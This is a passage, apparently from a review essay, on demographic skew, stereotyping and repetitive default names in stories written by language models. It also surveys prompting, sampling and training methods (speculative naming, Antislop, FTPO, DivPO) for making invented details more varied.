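To test whether the models favour whichever country the prompt names, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the unequal prompts for 195 countries, so that a mentor might be "from Iran" or "from Canada", and generated 292,500 stories with GPT-4.1 Nano. Only 172 stories gave a character another nationality, and it was always the weaker character, as the design made likely. Of these, 21 were among the 1,500 stories for the United States, a rate of 1.4%, compared with an average of 0.05% for the other 194 countries. A general habit of giving the second character a contrasting origin can't explain that gap, so the model does seem to treat American mentors differently.

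The rate fell from 3.6% in the older unequal stories to 1.4% in the new set. Either the newer model or the new wording, "from the United States" instead of "American", seems to have caused the drop. The paper argues that the change of model made little difference, but it compares the 1.4% with the 1.8% for all the older stories, which include neutral ones. The new set has no neutral stories. A cleaner experiment would leave both characters' origins open, which neither study did.

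**Women.** Counting how often women appear can give a misleading picture of how they are portrayed. In the neutral stories, women appear at 1.07 times their US census share. In the school stories they are mostly star students, and white girls have a subordination ratio of 0.25. At work, women of all races are generally in the weaker position, while white men are in the stronger one, with a ratio of 0.69. *More of the Same* (Mickel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about occupations. Women outnumbered men in the biographies and personas that models generated, but the words used for the two sexes still differed in familiar ways.

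**Patients.** A stereotype sometimes exaggerates a real difference. Zack and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write patient vignettes and found that it overstated differences in disease prevalence between groups. The sharpening described earlier would cause this even in a model that had learned the correct figures. Suppose 60% of the people with some disease belong to one group. Cubing the 60% and 40% shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives that group 77% of the cases. A student who practises on such cases will overestimate a real difference.

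### Who is left out

Between 71.0% and 84.1% of characters in the neutral stories count as white, depending on the model and setting, compared with 59.3% of the American population. Shieh and colleagues calculate a representation ratio by dividing each group's share of the characters by its share of the population. In the workplace stories, the ratio is 0.22 for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent and 0.66 for Pacific Islanders. The ratio for non-binary people is 0.10. Fewer than 3% of the romantic couples are anything other than a man and a woman.

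Two names account for much of the racial skew. In 75,000 neutral workplace stories written by the models, John appears 11,307 times and Sarah 8,731 times. If each story names its main character once, about 27% of the main characters are called John or Sarah. A model that keeps choosing the most probable name will usually choose one from the largest group, so smaller groups will disappear even if the model has learned nothing unfavourable about them. In that case, their erasure is a by-product of mode collapse, and a remedy for one would help with the other.

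First names are only a rough guide, though. A Black character called John counts as 88% white. The models produced no name that was more than 24% likely to belong to a Pacific Islander or more than 10% likely to belong to a Native American. That may reflect the names as much as the models, since members of both groups can have any first name. Voss's York lists avoid part of the problem because they include surnames, and all 200 look British. If just 3% of York's residents had non-British surnames, only about one in 440 random samples of 200 residents would include none of them.

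Immigrants are even rarer. Only 210 of the 250,000 neutral stories, or 0.08%, give a character a nationality besides American. Nguyen and colleagues report 1.8%, which is the share among neutral stories that mention a foreign country, and contrast it with the 14.3% of people in the United States who were born abroad. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because a 100-word story rarely mentions where anyone was born, and its hero may be an immigrant without the narrator saying so.

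A foreign country can be prominent in a model's output while its people are nearly absent. In the neutral stories, a foreign country is about 55 times as likely to appear through its food, its language or a holiday there as through a person. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) asked models for suggestions about food, clothing and customs. Even when the user gave no name, the answers drew disproportionately on a few cultures, most often those of Japan and India.

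In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund closely read generated stories in Swedish and English instead of counting names. They too found that models often treat dominant identities as the default, which is ex-nomination in Crawford's sense. In the text, this means that a story mentions a character's origin only when it departs from the norm. For example, a story by Claude 2.0 introduces a poker pupil with the words "Though she was French".

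### Members made alike

In early work on flattening, researchers told the model which group to describe. *Marked Personas* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to portray people from various groups, then identified the words that set each group apart from an unmarked default, such as white people or men. The models' portraits contained more racial stereotypes than portraits people had written from the same prompts. This is one of the few results in the area with a human baseline. *CoMPosT* (2023) counted a simulated person as a caricature if the text both differed recognisably from a generic simulation and exaggerated the group's traits. GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when simulating political and marginalised groups.

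Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson wrote about the same problem in 2025 for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. Nguyen and colleagues cite that article for two failures: a model may give outsiders' stereotypes of a group instead of its members' own experience, and it may lose the differences between members. The second failure would be serious in a survey even if the model got the most common answer right. If 60% of a group supports a policy and every simulated member supports it, the researcher won't learn that a minority doesn't.

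When the prompt doesn't specify a character's group, flattening shows up in the range of parts that each group's members play. The older stories have 150 possible parts, one in each of the 50 neutral prompts and two, a stronger and a weaker, in each of the 50 unequal prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recorded how the characters from every country with more than 15 characters were spread over these parts, then grouped countries with similar patterns. The effective numbers below are converted from their reported entropies.

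| Countries | Most frequent part | Its share | Effective number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee whom a software developer mentors | 59.3% | 6.7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Doctor's patient | 57.5% | 7.5 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Nurse's patient | 50.5% | 7.8 |
| France, Japan, Brazil and 11 others | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 19.3 |
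| China, Mexico, South Korea and four others | Struggling pupil in a language class | 17.7% | 25.3 |

More than half the Guatemalans, Kenyans and Syrians in these stories are patients of an American doctor. In one GPT-4 story, set in a "makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala", the doctor is named Elizabeth Osborne, but the girl she saves is unnamed. Stories like this flatten groups of people even when no names are repeated.

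The pattern does not split cleanly between rich and poor countries. The group with the widest range of parts includes China, Mexico, Ecuador, Thailand and Venezuela, while Russia and Ukraine are in the narrowest. The number of stories also varies a great deal. Guatemala leads its group with only 144 characters, so part of the gap between 7 and 25 may arise because entropy estimates are biased low in small samples. The shares above 50% are harder to explain this way.

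Naming a country in the prompt doesn't remove the sameness. Nguyen and colleagues compared the phrases most typical of the GPT-4.1 Nano stories for the 135 members of the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, with those for the rest of the world. "Mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling" were more typical of the bloc's stories, and "final exam" and "coffee breaks" of the others. One of the bloc's stories gives the stronger role to Karim, an insurance salesman, but still uses stock scenery when he visits a shop in Kabul's marketplace, where insurance "was a foreign concept to many".

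A name can lead a model to assume cultural details. Pawar and colleagues measured this for users' names. They put one of 900 common first names from 30 countries into a prompt ("My name is …") and asked questions that had nothing to do with origin. With Korean or Russian names, the share of answers that assumed the matching culture rose by 0.4 to 0.5 in Llama 3. With Irish, Brazilian or Filipino names, it fell slightly. The experiment didn't test fictional characters, but a model that has just named a character "Chen" is in a similar position when it describes what the character eats.

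Flat characters don't always harm a group. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the protagonists of 200 human-written stories from a Reddit forum with those of 4,400 stories that eight models wrote from matching prompts. A model classified each protagonist on eight scales from literary theory, such as complex or simple. Generated protagonists were more often stylised, meaning closer to a stock type, and more often changed during the story. Most of their stories reached a clear resolution, unlike most of the human-written protagonists' stories. Both kinds were overwhelmingly coherent and fully described. Larger models didn't produce more varied protagonists than smaller ones.

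The classifier is imperfect, and the experts who labelled its test stories agreed only moderately with one another. More importantly, Brei and colleagues did not sort the protagonists by race, sex or nationality. If a model makes every character a little more like a stock type, readers lose something, but no group is made worse off relative to another. For flattening to count as a representational harm in Katzman's sense, it has to affect some groups more than others or add to a disadvantage a group already has.

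### A mixed cast of stock characters

The Claude models' default experts, Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okafor, are evidence against much of this, because all three are authorities in their fields. An older thriller might well have made them all white men. The typical Latina in the 2023 stories was Maria, who needed help with her homework, but by 2025 the typical Latina in stories from one company's models ran the laboratory. The two results come from different prompts, so they don't establish a trend, but they do mean that findings about Claude 2.0 or PaLM 2 can't be assumed to apply to newer models. Even the most recent model in the role studies above, GPT-4.1 Nano, is well behind the models people now use.

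Voss's protagonists support the same conclusion, since 30 of the 100 have Chinese or Spanish surnames although nothing in the prompt called for them. A critic who objects to erasure should consider this an improvement.

This improves only the balance between groups. Imagine a model that makes a third of its scientists Elena Vasquez, a third Marcus Chen and a third Amara Okafor. The groups are perfectly balanced, with an effective number of three, but the effective number of names within each group is one. Okafor, an Igbo surname from Nigeria, would have to represent every scientist of African descent, as Chen already represents everyone of East Asian descent in Voss's lists. No scientist would be named Kim, Nguyen or Tanaka. Readers who saw the same three names often enough might start to see them as a formula, which would undo some of the good of including them.

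It is less clear how much of this harms minorities in particular. The same model called nearly everyone in York Eleanor or Thomas, and few people would say this harmed the English. A stock Okafor might still shape readers' picture of a group more than a stock Eleanor does, because readers know English women from countless other books but may come across no other Nigerian scientist all year. This is plausible, but the name lists contain no evidence about the effect on readers.

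Shared names are also weak evidence that AI-written stories make members of a group seem alike. Two characters called Elena Vasquez could differ in age, temper, politics and everything else that matters in a story. To show that Latina scientists are alike in more than name, a researcher would have to collect several hundred of these characters, remove their names, and compare their traits with those of scientists from other groups in the same stories. Nguyen and colleagues' table of parts comes closest to this, but it covers nationalities in older models. For the current stock experts, the evidence of flattening is still their names.

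Correcting one form of misrepresentation can worsen another. Katzman and colleagues give the example of labeling photographs of Black and white football players. Requiring the same labels for both groups would prevent stereotypes but could also hide the part that race plays in the players' lives. A model that drew every character's surname from a single worldwide list would have the same problem in a story about a Nigerian family.

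### From a skewed output to a harmed reader

Definitions of representational harm differ on whether a text must have readers to be harmful. Corvi and colleagues define it as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, which occurs as soon as a system generates the text. Effects on people's beliefs or feelings may come then or later. They contrast this with the view of Chien and Danks (2024), who count only the effects on people's minds. A story that somebody generates and deletes unread would therefore be harmful only under Corvi and colleagues' definition.

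The first view makes the harm easy to measure, because measuring it requires only the output, but it assumes the conclusion in its definition of harm. Many people who worry about Maria the struggling student presumably think the character has effects in the world, such as changing what a teacher expects of a real Maria. That claim could be false even if every count in this section is correct.

Suppose a pupil reads ten stories about a star student and a struggling one, spread over subjects and models as in the 2023 collection. The pupil has about an 86% chance of meeting at least one struggling Maria, but under a 5% chance of meeting a Maria who is the star. The imbalance is large enough for an individual reader to encounter, not just to detect across half a million texts. However, someone who asks a chatbot for one story a year will hardly notice any pattern.

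The evidence on how these details affect readers is indirect. Shieh and colleagues rely on psychological experiments about priming, in which people see words connected with a group and then behave or perform differently. In the best-known version, stereotype threat, a reminder of a stereotype lowers the test scores of the people it concerns. But the word lists in such experiments point to a group much more explicitly than a name in a story does. One list that the paper reproduces includes "kimono", "chopsticks" and "Chinatown" alongside the surnames Chang and Wong. Several famous priming results have also failed to replicate. Shieh and colleagues did not test any of the 500,000 stories on readers, and Nguyen and colleagues' study involved no human participants either.

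In field experiments on hiring that Pawar and colleagues cite, applicants with ethnically distinctive names received fewer opportunities than others, which shows that a name alone can matter. Employers drew conclusions from the names based on associations they already held. The experiments can't show whether reading stories full of stock names strengthens such associations, or whether repeated appearances of a character like Dr Elena Vasquez might weaken them.

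A direct test of the effect on readers would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one group twenty stories with a model's default cast and another group the same stories with the roles and names shuffled. Some weeks later, both groups would judge unrelated school reports or job applications with the names varied. Corvi and colleagues recommend studies of this general kind, which follow behaviour over time under different conditions, for a related harm, the loss of people's ability to take part in public debate. The models' output misrepresents several groups, but its effect on readers is unknown because nobody has yet run such a study on generated fiction.

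The argument needs fewer assumptions when people use generated characters to learn what a group is like. Medical students, for example, are supposed to learn from invented cases how common a disease is in different groups. In October 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security reported completing a pilot in which immigration officers practised asylum interviews with generative AI playing the refugees. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that system, and its designers may have written the refugees' histories themselves. But if a model supplied the histories, and most of its Guatemalans were the same frail patient from the same village, an officer would start real interviews with a mistaken idea of whom to expect.

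## Methods that make invented details more varied

Raising the temperature does little to vary a model's details where one option dominates, as with Marcus Chen. In the tests where Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o target probabilities to follow, its top option led the next by between 3.75 and more than 16 nats. For the smallest lead, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the top option's odds over the second from 43 to 1 to about 7 to 1. With a lead of 14 nats, the model still picks the second option only once in 1,100 draws at temperature 2.

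Rewording the request helps more than raising the temperature. In the same researchers' survey test, a temperature of 1.5 brought the pooled answers of GPT-4o's simulated respondents 0.015 closer to the real ones in total variation distance. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona between requests brought them 0.112 closer. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had no effect.

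A high temperature also lowers quality. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B invent random people, and quality fell sharply as they raised the temperature. Min-p sampling is meant to limit this loss by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. It can't make a stock name like Marcus Chen less common. If Marcus has 97% of the probability and the cut-off is a tenth of that, min-p discards every other token and the probability of Marcus rises to 100%.

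### A list instead of a single answer

Verbalized sampling avoids the problem by asking the model for several answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues proposed it alongside their theory of typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A program, or a user with dice, draws one answer according to the stated probabilities. The draw has to happen outside the model, because letting the model pick its preferred answer brings the problem back.

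Suppose a model lists five names for a developer, giving Marcus Chen a probability of 35% and the others 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Marcus Chen's share of the final answers falls from nearly 100% to 35%. But if every user's request produces the same list, the probability that two answers share a name is still 0.25, the same as for four equally likely names. The method therefore works much better when the lists are long or differ between requests.

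The probabilities requested in verbalized sampling may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the simple request and 87.2% when the same request also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) used verbalized sampling as a baseline and discarded the stated probabilities.

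*Gacha Decoding* also reports a drawback for fiction. The model returned single sentences instead of stories unless the prompt specified a length, so the researchers asked for about 400 words per story. This problem does not arise with lists of names.

*Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods designed for a small set of answers start to repeat themselves well before a user exploring many options has seen enough. It proposes a decoding scheme for these long searches that needs no access to the model's internals.

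Some methods bring in randomness from outside. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses a random string to vary the model's choice. Lanchantin and colleagues cite work by Eldan and Li that required each story to include three randomly chosen words.

A user can also ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on 15 models and 12 topics. The strongest rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, the pooled embeddings spread over about 120 effective dimensions instead of 44, by one measure. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could assign to an idea, but the share it couldn't assign roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the new metaphors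 were good.

### Eight ways to name a character

Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these methods on names. Between May and July 2026, their 20 models wrote 44,782 stories, about 200 for each combination of model and strategy plus some supplementary runs. The changes in the table are averages over all 20 models, whose ordinary stories had a mean collision probability of 7.0%. (The 7.3% given earlier leaves out Llama 3.3, which rarely names its characters.)

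| Strategy | Change in collision probability, in points | English characters with a registered first name | Tokens, relative to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | – | 52.2% | 1 |
| Ask the model to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 45.6% | – |
| Ban the model's 20 commonest names | −5.1 | 20.2% | 1.34 |
| Name the characters in a second step | −4.3 | 39.1% | 2.99 |
| Have a reviewer check names against a database | −6.0 | 37.7% | 2.76 |
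| Draw from candidate names | −6.2 | 42.7% | about 3.3 |
| Draw from candidates, with a penalty for repeated names | −6.5 | 44.0% | 3.28 |
| Draw from candidates, with a strict limit on repeated names | −6.7 | 43.7% | 3.30 |

Asking the models to avoid clichés made repetition worse in 13 of the 20, though the average change was not statistically significant. Giving the model a list of forbidden names worked much better.

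The last three strategies share a procedure that Mozo Quesada and colleagues call speculative naming. The model first writes the story with numbered placeholders for its characters. In response to a second request, it proposes five sets of names that would fit, each with a probability, as in verbalized sampling. A program then chooses a set and fills in the names.

The program can also take account of what it has seen before. It gives each name a score equal to its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or its share in the current run, whichever is larger. If set i has stated probability p_i and its names have a total score of s_i, the program chooses it with probability

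P(i) = p_i exp(−λ s_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(−λ s_j),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gives 50% to a set containing Elara, who makes up 20% of its usual characters, and 10% to a set of names it has never used. With no penalty, the Elara set is five times as likely as the other. With λ at 10, its weight shrinks by a factor of exp(−2), from 0.5 to 0.068, and the new names win about three times in five. The strict version rejects every set that contains a name with a score of 2% or more, then takes the most probable set left.

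With the strict limit, the mean collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.4% across the 19 models that regularly name their characters. Drawing from candidates without any penalty was enough to lower it to 0.8%. Naming the characters separately, which is part of that procedure, lowered it by 4.3 points on its own.

The running count matters most over a long series of stories. In a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 without the count, Elara remained the most common name throughout, at 9% to 12% of characters. When the count was used, that name soon dropped out, and Kaelen settled at 4% to 6%. For all 19 models, the most common name in the run without a count ended with a smaller share under the strict limit. The count starts only after 50 names, so the earliest stories in each run were more repetitive.

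The 0.4% figure makes the method look better than it is. The tracker normally works on first names, but the collision figure counts full names, so Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne do not match. This hardly affects ordinary stories, in which 3% to 5% of names include a surname, but it matters more under speculative naming, where about 40% do. By first name alone, the strict limit leaves a collision probability of 1.0%, compared with 1.1% for the reviewer. The strict limit is still a large improvement on 7.3%, but it is barely better than the reviewer, which uses fewer tokens on average. The reviewer's token use is less predictable, because it may send a story back up to three times, and individual stories used from 470 to 16,885 tokens.

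In the four model families where hidden reasoning is optional, collisions rose by 0.1 to 2.6 points when it was on. Showing the model the five pictograms as an image instead of as a list of words reduced repetition in four of five families, by 42% to 90% for the Qwen models.

**Whether readers like the new names.** Three readers, one of them the paper's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. They judged the names from the strict limit more natural in six of the eight pairs with a clear majority, and tied on four others. But they judged the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically significant, and with only eight decided pairs, even seven wins would not have been. The only significant result was for the reviewer strategy, which readers preferred to ordinary stories in eight of nine decided pairs. Since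 there were nine tests in all, three questions for each of three comparisons, one such result could well be luck. The test is too small to rule out a mild dislike of the new names, though it can rule out a strong one.

### When a banned name makes room for another

Displacement, in which new default details replace old ones, happens because removing one option raises the probabilities of the others. In Voss's lists, 47 of the 100 plumbers are named Frank and 23 Mario. Removing Frank and rescaling the rest would give Mario 43%, almost as large a share as Frank had. An instruction in the prompt to avoid a detail also changes the relative probabilities of the others, but the result can be similar. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of answers. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of answers.

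Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured displacement by splitting the collision probability into two parts. One part comes from names that a model already gave to at least 2% of its ordinary characters, and the other comes from all remaining names.

| Strategy (19 models) | Collisions on old favourites | Collisions on other names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% |
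| Reviewer | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Candidates with a strict limit | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The ban nearly eliminated the old stock names, but new ones took their place. Gemma 3 named 68 characters Tiber before the ban and 44 Hemlock after it. Ministral 3, a model from the French company Mistral, went from 30 characters called Elias to 42 called Veyra. In Llama 3.3, the ban increased repetition, and the collision probability rose from 2.8% to 8.1%. It had used proper names in only 12% of its stories, but with a list of forbidden names in the prompt it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

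The ban removed 6.8 points of collisions on old names and added 1.2 on new ones, so more than four fifths of the reduction survived. The paper's conclusion that such lists "merely displace concentration" is therefore too strong. The ban's worst effect was to make the names less ordinary. The share of English characters whose first name appears in the American register fell from 52% to 20%, and the German share fell from 43% to 9%. A name like Zorvath is no more useful than Frank to a novelist writing about an ordinary plumber.

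Candidate sampling did less damage, but the share of registered names still fell by 8.5 percentage points in English, 11 in Spanish and less than one in German. The most common names in the English stories were now Elowen and Kaelen, which sound like names from a fantasy novel. At 1.9% and 1.2% of characters, they were far less common than Elara had been.

### Blocking particular words and names

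Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can enforce a ban without mentioning it in the prompt. A crude method forbids the first token of each unwanted word, but this also blocks every other word that starts with that token. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) built a sampler that waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength from 0 to 1, and draws again.

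At a low strength, the model can still use a banned word when nothing else fits. For example, if a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, the model might give the banned word "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next candidate, "mural", 0.05%. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.99%. That is still about 20 times the probability of "mural", so min-p discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry". Similarly, a weak ban on "Elara" would let the model use the name when a user asks for it.

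At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase from a list of up to 8,000, and a model acting as judge rated the writing slightly higher than the original. Forbidding the first token of each phrase instead lowered the writing score to 28 out of 100 with the longest list. But going back so often reduced the sampler's output per second by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. A list of twenty names would presumably slow the sampler much less.

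The same team's Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the ban into the model's weights, so the finished model runs at normal speed. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase. One might end with "Once upon a time, Princess", with Elara as the rejected next token and Madelyne, Nadia, Freya and Isolde as acceptable ones. The sampler produces these examples automatically whenever it backtracks.

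If y(r) is the score of the rejected token and y(c) that of an acceptable one, the main part of the training loss is a weighted average over the acceptable tokens of

log(1 + exp(m − (y(c) − y(r)))),

which shrinks as the acceptable token pulls ahead. The weight falls to zero once the lead reaches the margin m. With the default margin of 2, training stops when each alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as Elara. If all four reached that lead and no other names were possible, Elara would have 3% of the probability. Two further terms penalise changes to the scores themselves, loosely for the tokens in question and strictly for the rest of the vocabulary.

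These restraints are essential. Without the margin's cut-off, the writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6. Paech and colleagues also compared FTPO with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) trained on the same examples. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B; models judged the writing.

| Training and number of banned patterns | Banned patterns removed | Writing score | Score on very long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
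|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO also removed 89% of banned patterns from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers had to train only the final layer to prevent repetition and errors.

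A count of banned patterns can't detect displacement, because a new favourite isn't on the list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues included an FTPO-trained version of the larger Gemma 3 27B among their 20 models, which allows a better test. With an ordinary request, its collision probability was 4.4%, about half the original model's 9.1%. Elara, which the original model gave to 42 characters, fell from second place to outside the top three. Flora entered the top three with 15 characters, but Tiber still led with 47. So training weakened the old favourites more than it created new ones. Fitzwilliam, which the paper cites as evidence of displacement in this model, reached 51 characters only when the prompt also banned the top 20 names.

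The training also carried over poorly between languages. It halved the concentration of stock sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged.

### Rewarding rare answers

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta take a different approach that needs no list of unwanted names. Their Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) changes which answers a model learns from. In ordinary preference tuning, the preferred answer in each pair is the one with the highest reward. For DivPO, the model first writes a pool of answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The preferred answer is then the rarest of those with a reward near the top, and the rejected answer is the most common of those near the bottom. The loss is the usual one for DPO,

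−log σ(β log(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))),

where y_c is the preferred answer, y_r the rejected one and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training reduces the loss by making the rare good answer more likely, relative to the starting model, than the common bad one.

They tested it on a request much like Voss's, for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B named more than a tenth of these people Astrid. Any answer in the right format earned the full reward, so the training pairs compared rare valid answers with common ones, and the model learned to avoid names like Astrid. Both training methods sampled new answers from the model as it learned. Each model then answered the request 10,000 times. The counts below are calculated from the published shares of distinct values.

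| Model | Answers in the right format | Different first names | Different cities | Different occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10,000 | 255 | 74 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,551 | 1,390 | 630 | 1,270 |
| Llama after ordinary DPO | 9,999 | 1,160 | 320 | 1,080 |
| Llama after DivPO | 9,980 | 5,190 | 4,530 | 6,490 |

The average share of distinct values rose more than sixfold, from 8.5% with ordinary DPO to 54.1%. The abstract reports this as a 45.6% gain in variety, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

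However, no real group of 9,980 people is likely to have 6,490 different jobs. The reward depended on the format and the training favoured rare answers, so nothing required the occupations to be plausible or the names to be real. A separate reward model did rate the answers about as highly as before.

The gains were smaller in writing that has to make sense as a whole. Asked to list five words for a story with a given title, models trained with DivPO gave 74.6% more variety than those trained with DPO, but with a 6.4% lower reward. Llama then turned such lists into one-paragraph stories. At nearly equal quality, 16 stories for the same title used about 737 different words with DivPO and 708 with DPO. With a looser quality threshold, the DivPO stories used 921 different words, but the reward was about 7% lower.

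### Changing what the training maximises

A developer can also leave the pairs alone and change the penalty that keeps the tuned model close to its reference model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Slocum and colleagues split the KL divergence into an entropy term and a cross-entropy term:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

In the standard objective, β multiplies both. Suppose it multiplies only the second, and the entropy H gets its own weight γ. Training then maximises

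Σ π(y) r(y) + γ H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y),

and the same steps as for the standard objective give the optimum

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/γ) exp(r(y)/γ).

When γ equals β, this is the usual result. A larger γ gives the reference model's probabilities an exponent below one, which flattens them.

In principle, this could cancel typicality bias. If raters add α log π_ref(y) to an answer's real usefulness, the exponent becomes (β + α)/γ, so setting γ to β + α restores it to 1. With the earlier estimate of 0.57 for α, and β at 0.1, γ would be 0.67. But this would also reduce the weight given to real usefulness. An answer whose true reward is higher by 0.1 would be 1.16 times as likely as an equally familiar rival, compared with 2.7 times under the standard objective. The weaker preference for useful answers hardly matters when a model is choosing a character's name, but it does matter when the model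 is answering a medical question.

Other proposals change the reward used in reinforcement learning. DARLING, as described in *String Seed of Thought*, adds a learned measure of diversity to that reward. Two newer methods, both from autumn 2026, train the model with a control for varying its answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses explicit "mode tokens", so that different tokens in the prompt lead to different kinds of answer. *PRISM* trains in a control that produces varied answers on demand. It reports that this keeps a model from settling on a single approach during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where repeated attempts are useful only if they differ.

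### Too little variety and too much

Neither DivPO nor the strict limit on names has a target level of variety, which is a weakness of both. In the Spanish register, each of the five most common names belongs to more than 2% of people, so a program that rejects any name with a 2% share could not reproduce that population, even if the model had learned its name frequencies perfectly. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that names repeat less under the strict limit than in human fiction, and suggest the milder penalty for anyone who wants natural levels of repetition.

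Over-dispersion means having more variety than the target, the opposite of mode collapse. Skobelev and colleagues studied both in September 2026, using the ratio

R = C(model) / C(target),

where C is the collision probability, or for long answers the average similarity of two answers. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the target, and a ratio below 1 means over-dispersion.

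Imperfect training can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose the target is two names at 50% each, so C is 0.5. If half of all training runs end at 60/40 and the other half at 40/60, their average matches the target, but each run has a C of 0.52 and a ratio of 1.04. Random error of this kind always adds repetition. But a model that starts by spreading its probability evenly over four names, two of them wrong, has a C of 0.25 and a ratio of 0.5, so it is too varied until training removes the wrong names.

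Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of KL(target ‖ model), so a model that learns the target closely enough must also closely match its variety. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0025 nats, which is demanding, but models often have smaller gaps than the bound allows.

To test this, they fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to it, rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

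In a programming test, the two Qwen models were too varied before fine-tuning. Their solutions differed more in structure than human programmers' solutions did, while the two Gemma models' solutions differed less. The ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models, and training on human solutions moved all of them towards 1. No one has yet done this for characters' names, but a developer could fine-tune a model in the same way on names from published novels or a civil register, after deciding which of those the model's names should resemble.

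### Whether retraining is necessary

Jiang and colleagues concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that repetition should be remedied in training, because min-p sampling had barely reduced it. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other methods, and that min-p had not been shown to increase variety in the first place. However, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* had found that changing sampling and prompts was not enough for book reviews and code. The comparison below suggests that whether training needs to change depends on the kind of detail.

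| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Effect | Displacement | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Temperature setting | None | Small if one option dominates | Ranking of options unchanged | Less coherent text |
| Rewording | Prompt | Very little | More varied text, no clear gain in ideas | Not measured | Not measured |
| List of banned names | Prompt | A third more tokens | Collisions from 7.3% to 1.6% | Strong (Hemlock, Veyra) | Far fewer real names |
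| Candidate names, no count | Prompt and a short program | About 3.3 times the tokens | Collisions from 7.3% to 0.8% | Old favourites persist | Somewhat fewer real names |
| Candidate names, strict limit | The same, plus a record of past names | 3.3 times the tokens | Collisions from 7.3% to 0.4% (1.0% by first name) | Slight (Kaelen) | No clear preference in a small test |
| Antislop sampler | Token probabilities | 69% to 96% less output per second with long lists | All banned phrases removed | Not measured | None found |
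| FTPO | Weights | Training for each model | 66% to 92% of banned patterns removed | Some (Flora) | Under 2% on short stories, up to 7% on long ones |
| DivPO | Weights | Training for each model | 4.5 times as many first names as DPO | Commonest names more even | 6% lower reward on story words |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Weights and about 3,000 examples | Training for each model | Variety within 10% of people's in surveys | Not measured | Small datasets can worsen the match |

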